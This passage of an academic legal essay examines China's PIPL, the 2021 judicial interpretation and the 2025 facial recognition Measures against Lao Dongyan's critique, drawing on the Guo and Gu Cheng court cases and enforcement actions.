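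But neither instrument requires anyone to verify the deletion. The processor need not provide a witness, a certificate or a list of the places where it kept copies. Article 54 of the PIPL requires regular compliance audits, which the processor arranges itself. Regulators can inspect its premises and can order an outside audit if they find a substantial risk or a security incident, but an ordinary deletion request triggers neither. Someone in Guo's position could use the right of access in Article 45 to ask what data the park still held, but would have to rely on the park's answer.

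The burden of proof may help indirectly. Article 4 counts deletion as a form of processing, so a claimant could argue that the company must prove it deleted the data properly, though a court would have to accept that argument. Article 47 lets a processor keep data that are technically difficult to delete if it only stores and protects them. Without an outside check, a customer cannot easily tell real technical difficulty from an excuse. Lao's criticism therefore stands, although the right to deletion is much broader than the one she called a cake drawn on paper.

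### Necessity after Article 28

Articles 6 and 28 of the PIPL give more content to the principles that the Guo courts barely explained. Article 55 requires processors to carry out an impact assessment before they handle facial data. Under Article 56, the assessment must cover the effects and security risks, whether the purpose and method are lawful, proper and necessary, and whether the safeguards match the risks. Processors must keep the assessment for at least three years.

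A park that could check identity cards instead of faces would have trouble passing this test. It would also have to show what its reasons were before it installed the gates, which makes it harder to invent a justification after a customer sues.

A judge could still avoid Lao's objection by choosing how to define the purpose of the face scan. An identity card is enough to confirm that a visitor owns the pass, but a face scan may look necessary if the purpose is to admit thousands of pass holders quickly. The PIPL does not define "sufficient necessity" or specify how much weight to give speed. It also lets the company write its own assessment, with no general duty to publish it or get a regulator's approval. A sceptical judge could use the new rules to reject the Guo courts' reasoning, but another judge could still repeat it.

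### Are faces a special case?

Lao's fifth criticism was that the courts applied no stricter standard to biometric data. The PIPL sets one, but most of it applies equally to bank accounts and medical records. Article 32 allows for licences and other restrictions under other laws, but the PIPL itself does not require a licence to scan faces.

Article 26 sets stricter rules for public places, where equipment that captures images or identifies people must be necessary for public security, comply with state rules and have a conspicuous sign. The operator may use the data only for public security unless it obtains separate consent for another purpose.

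The effect on a park gate depends on how far that exception extends. It comes at the end of the sentence on using the data, not in the sentence on installing the equipment. Read literally, Article 26 would go beyond requiring consent, because it would bar a gate that a park installed only to check tickets even if every visitor consented. On a looser reading, separate consent could justify the gate as well, and visitors would again have to argue about whether it was necessary. The 2021 Interpretation's ban on unlawful scanning does not settle the matter, because it depends on what other laws allow.

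Neither the 2021 Interpretation nor the PIPL prohibits facial recognition in principle. Wang Yuan, also at Tsinghua, contrasts this with European law in *敏感个人信息的概念界定与要素判断* (2022), and adds that the Chinese definition of sensitive information lacks clear criteria for what it covers. Article 62 of the PIPL left specific rules on facial recognition to the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which did not issue its *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* until 2025.

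The Interpretation and the PIPL give the least attention to Lao's concern about society as a whole. An assessment under Article 56 of the PIPL covers one processor's project and its effects on individuals, so a hundred facial recognition gates could each pass even if together they let someone follow a person across a city. Mei warns that a focus on individual interests can hide the public task of controlling such risks.

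### Proof of security

Lao's last criticism, about the burden of proof, has the clearest remedy. Under the 2021 Interpretation, the park would have had to prove that it complied. Article 69 of the PIPL likewise makes a processor liable for harm unless it proves it was not at fault.

The legislative record shows that lawmakers chose this rule deliberately. Under the first draft, a processor that proved it was not at fault could have its liability reduced or removed. On 16 April 2021, a week after the appeal judgment, the committee revising the bill proposed an express presumption of fault instead. The first draft was arguably harder on companies, since proving they were not at fault did not guarantee that they would escape liability.

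However, Article 69 presumes only fault. A claimant seeking damages under it still has to show harm and trace it to one processor, which is the difficulty Ding described. The presumption solves Guo's problem of seeing inside one park's systems, but it doesn't help a fraud victim work out which company to sue.

### Public security and the state

In 2019 Lao demanded that public authorities have clear legal authorisation before collecting ordinary citizens' face data. Article 33 applies the PIPL to state organs, and Article 37 extends the rules for state organs to other bodies legally authorised to manage public affairs. Under Article 34, state organs may process personal information only as far as their statutory duties require, and must keep to the powers and procedures set out in laws and administrative regulations.

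This partly meets her demand. Article 34 requires an agency to have a legal power, but that power need not mention facial recognition, so officials could argue that a general duty to keep order is enough. The power can also come from administrative regulations, which are issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, so the executive can authorise its own agencies without a new statute.

Consent offers little protection against state organs, because Article 13 waives it for statutory duties. Article 35 still requires them to notify people, unless the law requires secrecy or makes notice unnecessary, or notice would obstruct their work. Article 36 requires them to store the data in China and to carry out a security assessment before sending any abroad. This protects the data from foreign access but doesn't address Lao's fear that officials in China will misuse it.

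Zhao Hong, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argues for a narrow reading of the waiver in *告知同意在政府履职行为中的适用与限制* (2022). In Zhao's view, an agency should be exempt from the consent requirement only when it is exercising a particular legal power and the processing is necessary for it. Zhao also holds that the PIPL still requires the state to get consent in some cases, especially for sensitive information. This reading would meet much of Lao's demand if courts and officials adopted it, but they can find support for a broader one in the law's text.

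The Beijing subway plan shows how much depends on the stated purpose. Its planners justified face scans on grounds of efficiency, which would not satisfy Article 26. But the PIPL does not define "public security", and the planners could easily have called the same scans a security measure, since they meant to install them at security checks. The law would still restrict reuse of the data, so a passenger credit system would need its own justification.

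Lao had also wanted companies to obtain explicit consent before giving face data to government agencies, with only narrow exceptions. Article 23 of the PIPL requires separate consent when one processor provides data to another. But a company with a legal duty to hand over data can rely on the waiver in Article 13, which covers all statutory obligations. The PIPL therefore does little to address her fear that the government in effect controls whatever data companies hold.

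Enforcement against the state is also weaker. Under Article 68, a superior body or a data protection authority can order a state organ to correct a violation, and the officials responsible face disciplinary action. Article 68 has no equivalent of the large fines in Article 66. The 2021 Interpretation adds little, because its Article 1 covers civil disputes between parties of equal status. In *You have a choice*, Shen accordingly describes it as a way for people to refuse face scans by private businesses.

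### The official case for balance

Officials presented both instruments as serving economic goals as well as protection, and never as a campaign against facial recognition. In the preamble to the 2021 Interpretation, the Supreme People's Court says it aims to protect the parties' rights and promote the digital economy. The official explanation of the draft PIPL describes data as a new factor of production and calls for protection and use together.

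A People's Daily commentary, *对滥用人脸识别说“不”* (2021), defends the compromise. It argues that the exemptions from liability balance individual and public interests, and that not applying the rules retroactively balances punishment against encouragement of digital technology. There is good reason not to punish companies under rules that did not yet exist. But Lao objected to this view of the courts' role, writing that judges should not strengthen the already powerful in the name of protecting industry and the digital economy.

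The two positions conflict over face data that companies already held. A gate operator could have collected thousands of faces without valid consent before August 2021 and still be storing them. Zhang Xinbao, a law professor at Renmin University, told 法治日报 (2021), a legal newspaper, that there was no clear rule on such data when the PIPL took effect. Zhang wanted courts to judge conduct before and after that date separately. If a company's handling fell short of the new standard, he thought regulators should make it correct the problem or obtain the missing consent, or else forbid it to do anything with the data except store and protect them. This would spare companies punishment for past conduct without letting them keep using the data as before.

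## Lao's case for prohibition with exceptions, and the rules since 2022

In the last part of her 2022 article, Lao argues that facial recognition should be prohibited unless an exception applies. She starts by rejecting the idea that technology is neutral, which she calls misleading and irresponsible. Defenders of facial recognition often express this idea by comparing technology to a kitchen knife, which does good or harm depending on who holds it.

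### The kitchen knife

Lao's main argument is that the people a technology will affect have no say while it is being developed. Developers choose what to build and how, mostly for economic reasons, and they build in their own values and interests. With companies and the government driving facial recognition, nobody gave the public's interests much weight. She argues that the belief that technology is neutral makes this worse, because it keeps development out of public view until the best time to intervene has passed.

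The knife comparison has some merit. Similar matching software can unlock a phone for its owner or pick one person out of a crowd, and a law can restrict searching crowds without restricting phone unlocking. Chinese criminal law, which Lao cites, partly works this way. It punishes people who give technical support to online crime only if they know about the crime. But it also punishes people who supply programs made specifically for breaking into computers, a rule that depends on what the tool was designed to do.

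Unlike a knife, however, a facial recognition system can record the people who pass it. Anyone can own a knife, but few besides governments and big companies have the cameras and large database of faces needed to track people across a city. Design choices made before anyone uses the system also matter, because a device that stores faces locally gives a bad operator less data to misuse than a central server does.

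Lao is less convincing when she borrows technology theorist Brian Arthur's idea that technology is alive and creates itself. If technology grows on its own, it is hard to blame companies and the state for its shape. Arthur's definition is also so broad, as she notes, that contracts and statutes count as technologies. And if every technology carries its makers' values, so do self-driving cars, which she would allow. Her argument is a good reason to examine technologies early, but a legislature can't use it to decide which ones to prohibit.

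### Three classes of technology

To decide that, Lao looks at the kind of risk, its size and whether the harm can be undone. She describes three ways the law treats new technologies.

| Legal treatment | Lao's example | Her criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Implanting gene-edited or cloned embryos | Incalculable risk that is hard to reverse, and near-unanimous moral condemnation |
| Prohibited in principle, with exceptions | Facial recognition | Large benefits, but unpredictable risks to values such as freedom, human rights and democracy |
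| Allowed if compliant | Self-driving cars | Benefits exceed risks, the risks are fairly controllable, and no group is unfairly disadvantaged |

Lao writes that societies which cherish freedom and democracy may choose to prohibit technologies like facial recognition in principle. She does not explicitly say that China must do so, but the way she describes these societies leaves little doubt that she wants it to.

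Lao's criteria are loose, because she offers no way to measure an unpredictable risk, and a fatal car crash is as irreversible as a leak of facial data. Her example of a ban, on implanting gene-edited embryos, prohibits one use of gene editing, so it fits the view that law should regulate uses rather than technologies. The better reason for treating facial recognition differently from cars is that officials can count car crashes but not the people who stay away from a meeting because a camera might recognise them.

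### The European model

Lao's model for the middle category is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which she reads as prohibiting the processing of biometric data in principle and permitting it by exception. That is a fair reading of Article 9, with some limits. The article prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, then lists ten exceptions. It regulates data, not the technology itself, and an ordinary photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow identification.

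Explicit consent is the first exception in Article 9. A European zoo could therefore try to justify face gates for visitors who freely agree, though it would still have to show that it needed the data and give visitors a genuine choice. This exception fits poorly with Lao's view that consent protects people less and less. Article 9 is also an incomplete model for regulating the state surveillance that worried her most, because police use mostly falls under a separate directive.

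If China copied the European approach, its courts would start from the rule that scanning faces is prohibited. The PIPL allows a processor to scan faces if it meets the conditions, but under a prohibition the processor would first have to find an exception, and doubtful cases would go against it. Lao does not list the exceptions she would accept. The closest she comes is the four conditions she set for businesses in 2019.

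### Who should carry the risk

Lao also proposes rules for dividing a technology's risks. Lawmakers and judges should first ask who created the risk or helped to create it, and keep each party's share of the risk in proportion to its gain. They should then consider who can best prevent the harm and what behaviour a given division would encourage. Lao also argues that powerful parties must not be able to push their risks onto others.

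In Guo's case, all of these tests point to the park, which installed the gates, gained from faster entry and controlled the security. They are harder to apply when an outsider attacks the system. *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？* (马, 于 and 王, 2026) describes a case in which two men used AI-generated videos of other people's faces to get into those people's shopping accounts, then sold the delivery addresses and shopping-cart data. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which had decided Guo's appeal in 2021, found that the men had infringed many people's rights and interests in their personal information and harmed the public interest.

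Ye Yongqing, a judge's assistant at the court, told Ma and colleagues that biometric information deserves the strictest protection and that judges should look beyond individual losses. Lao had wanted this attitude from the same court five years earlier, although it is easier to be strict with fraudsters than with a business that uses facial recognition at its entrance.

The two men created the immediate danger, but the platform had chosen to rely on faces, presumably benefited from quick logins, and could add another check. Lao's rules would probably place part of the burden on the platform, although it was also a victim of the attack. Wei Jiaqi, an expert at a security company, made a similar argument in an interview with 崔 (2026), in *热点回应丨“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级*. Wei wanted platforms to strengthen their defences and said nobody should simply shift security risks onto ordinary users. Unlike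 Lao, Wei also warned against rejecting a technology because people might abuse it.

### Lao's posts of 2022

Face scans were spreading while Lao was arguing for prohibition. On 29 January 2022 she wrote on Weibo, a Chinese microblog platform, that public opposition had stopped the Beijing subway's plan for face scans two years earlier, but that five stations had since quietly introduced them and a full rollout was likely soon. She added that housing compounds, shopping malls and schools were also adopting the technology in the name of epidemic control. CCAS, an Indian research centre on China, translates the passage and reports that the post disappeared within 20 minutes. Taiwan News describes what is apparently the same text as a speech posted on WeChat and deleted after two hours.

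In May she objected to a new link between Beijing's transport ticketing and the health-code app that people needed to enter public places. She argued that it gave the authorities instant access to people's identities, movements and social connections, and that they could keep using the app to restrict movement indefinitely. According to RFA's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance*, she dismissed official promises to use the data only for disease control and called for legislation, because victims of a leak would otherwise have no redress. The PIPL had been in force for six months by then, so she evidently did not think it restrained the state enough.

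Censors deleted the first of the May posts. In September Lao's Weibo account, which had more than 400,000 followers, was empty, and she declined to discuss it with Chen, a reporter for the South China Morning Post.

### Gu Cheng and the apartment door

The Tianjin No. 1 Intermediate People's Court decided Gu Cheng's case in May, the same month as Lao's posts. Gu lived in an apartment complex whose manager accepted only face scans at the door. He had agreed to the scan when he moved in but later objected several times. He asked the court to order the deletion of his face data, including any copies that suppliers held, and to make the manager confirm the deletion in writing. He also asked for another way to enter and 6,600 yuan in lawyer's fees.

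The district court rejected all of Gu's claims. It faulted him for producing no evidence that the manager had leaked, altered or lost his data, and it accepted that the building needed face scans for epidemic control. Lao had criticised the same approach to proof in the Guo judgments.

The Tianjin appeal court reversed the decision on 18 May 2022. It treated the case as one about personal information, so Gu did not have to prove a leak. The court rejected the manager's claim that epidemic rules required face scans, for which the manager had no evidence. The manager also could not rely on the owners' committee's approval of the system, because the 2021 Interpretation protects each resident who objects. The court gave the manager's Tianjin branch five days to delete Gu's data and provide another method of entry, and ordered it to pay his lawyer's fee of 6,200 yuan.

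Gu thus got the choice that Lao's neighbours had obtained from worried officials. He also recovered his legal costs, which Lao had not allowed for in her forecast about rational victims. But the court refused written confirmation of the deletion without explaining why, so Gu, like Guo, had to trust the company that it had happened.

The court also found the system lawful because it identified people more precisely and made entry safer and faster. Lao had criticized this reasoning in the Guo case. The Tianjin judgment lets a manager scan everyone who agrees and make an exception for anyone who complains, whereas Lao's standard would have required the manager to justify the scanner before installing it.

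### The 2025 Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued detailed national rules in March 2025, which took effect on 1 June. No comment by Lao on these 2025 Measures or their 2023 draft has turned up, though she may well have made one, since the deletions have left gaps in her public record. The comparison between the Measures and her criteria is therefore not her own.

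Article 4 repeats the PIPL's requirements on purpose and necessity. Baker McKenzie's *China* (2025), a law firm's commentary, suggests that a face scan can be "sufficiently" necessary if it has practical value, such as greater security or convenience. If courts agree, the park's faster queue would again be enough to show necessity, and Lao's objection to the Guo judgments would also apply to the new rules.

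Article 10 helps people like Guo more. A processor may not make face scans the only means of verification if another method can achieve the same purpose or meet equivalent business requirements. It must give anyone who refuses a scan another reasonable and convenient way to prove their identity, unless national rules provide otherwise. Because the article concerns ways of verifying identity, a park probably could not comply by offering single tickets to a pass holder who refuses a scan. It would have to check the same pass in another way, much as Lao had argued.

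Several other duties apply before and after a scan:

- The processor must give the explanations that the PIPL requires and offer an easy way to withdraw consent.
- Face data must stay on the scanning device, and the processor may not send it over the internet without separate consent or a legal basis. It may keep the data only as long as the purpose requires.
- After a major security incident or a change of purpose or method, the processor must repeat the impact assessment that the PIPL already requires.
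- A processor that stores the faces of 100,000 people must file its assessment and other details with the provincial internet regulator within 30 working days.

The storage rule addresses one of Lao's worries from 2020, when officials in her compound could not say where residents' face data should be stored. The assessment is a weaker check, because the processor still writes it and most small operators will never have to file it.

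Article 13 allows facial recognition equipment in public places only where public security requires it, and the collection area must be marked and reasonably limited. It bans such equipment in hotel rooms, public baths, changing rooms and toilets. Read literally, it would rule out a zoo gate that only checks tickets, as would Article 26 of the PIPL. But the regulator told China Daily, in *Facial recognition concerns addressed* (2025), that the rule on alternatives was aimed particularly at hotel check-ins and residential compounds. The regulator seems to expect scanners at hotel desks, provided guests can decline, so Article 13 may not be applied literally.

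Article 11 encourages processors to verify people through the national population database or the state's online identity service, so that fewer companies collect faces. This would leave fewer poorly protected private databases but make the state more central to everyday identity checks. The identity service also uses faces. According to Tsinghua University's user guide, people who link their university account to the national app have to blink, turn their heads and open their mouths for a scan. CHRD and ARTICLE 19's *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) warns that the scheme, published in draft in July 2024, would further restrict online expression. Lao fears that the government controls whatever data companies hold, so she has reason to worry about Article 11 even though it would reduce the number of copies of face data.

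### What the regulators loosened

The August 2023 draft was closer to Lao's position. Under it, processors were to prefer non-biometric methods that served the same purpose equally well. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, took the draft's necessity requirement to mean that facial recognition could be used only when no other method could achieve the purpose, which is almost exactly Lao's test. The final text only bars processors from making face scans the sole option.

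The draft also restricted the use of facial recognition to infer race, religion, health or social class, and limited remote identification without people noticing to security needs and emergencies. It barred face scans from replacing manual checks in matters such as social assistance, and required organizations to file once they held the faces of 10,000 people. The final Measures contain none of these specific limits and raise the filing threshold to 100,000. The 2021 Interpretation had given residents the right to an alternative, however, and the regulators extended that right to nearly all face verification.

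According to Baker McKenzie, the internet regulator wanted to avoid excessive restraints and balance data security with innovation. *New Rules on Facial Recognition Released* (Wang, 2025) quotes an official who also spoke of balancing development and security while encouraging use of the technology. These reasons suit a technology in Lao's third class, which may be used as long as it complies with the rules.

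The exemption for research conflicts most directly with Lao's argument. The draft covered companies that provide facial recognition products and services, but Article 2 of the final text excludes processing faces for research, development and algorithm training. Lao had complained that development escapes public scrutiny until it is too late. CSET's introduction to its English translation calls the exemption a loophole that allows apparently unrestricted use. This probably overstates the exemption's effect, because the PIPL still applies to personal data and, as Baker McKenzie argues, developers should keep following its general requirements. But the face-specific rules do not cover the stage when Lao thinks developers build in their values.

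### Enforcement

The Measures set no fines and leave penalties to other laws, chiefly the PIPL. Regulators had acted before the Measures took effect. *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China?* (Gong and Luo, 2025) describes a property developer that put up signs announcing face collection at its site. The authority found that the signs did not give the true purpose, method and scope of the collection, and that the company had not obtained consent. The courts in the Guo case had accepted a similar notice about fingerprints. In March 2025, four agencies included facial recognition in public places in that year's campaign against the misuse of personal data, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025).

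Prosecutors can act without waiting for a customer to sue. In October 2026, prosecutors in Shanghai's Huangpu district concluded a public-interest case over a photo booth in a park that used AI to show visitors their "future baby". China Youth Online's *注意！这些场景，人脸信息容易遭到违规采集* (2026) reports that the booth's terms provided for permanent storage and reuse, and that people who entered the app could not withdraw their consent. The company had many similar operations in Shanghai and possibly nationwide, so the case could affect far more people than Guo's did. However, the 2025 Measures may not cover such a booth, because they apply to technology that uses a face to establish identity, and the booth can generate a picture of a baby without identifying the visitors.
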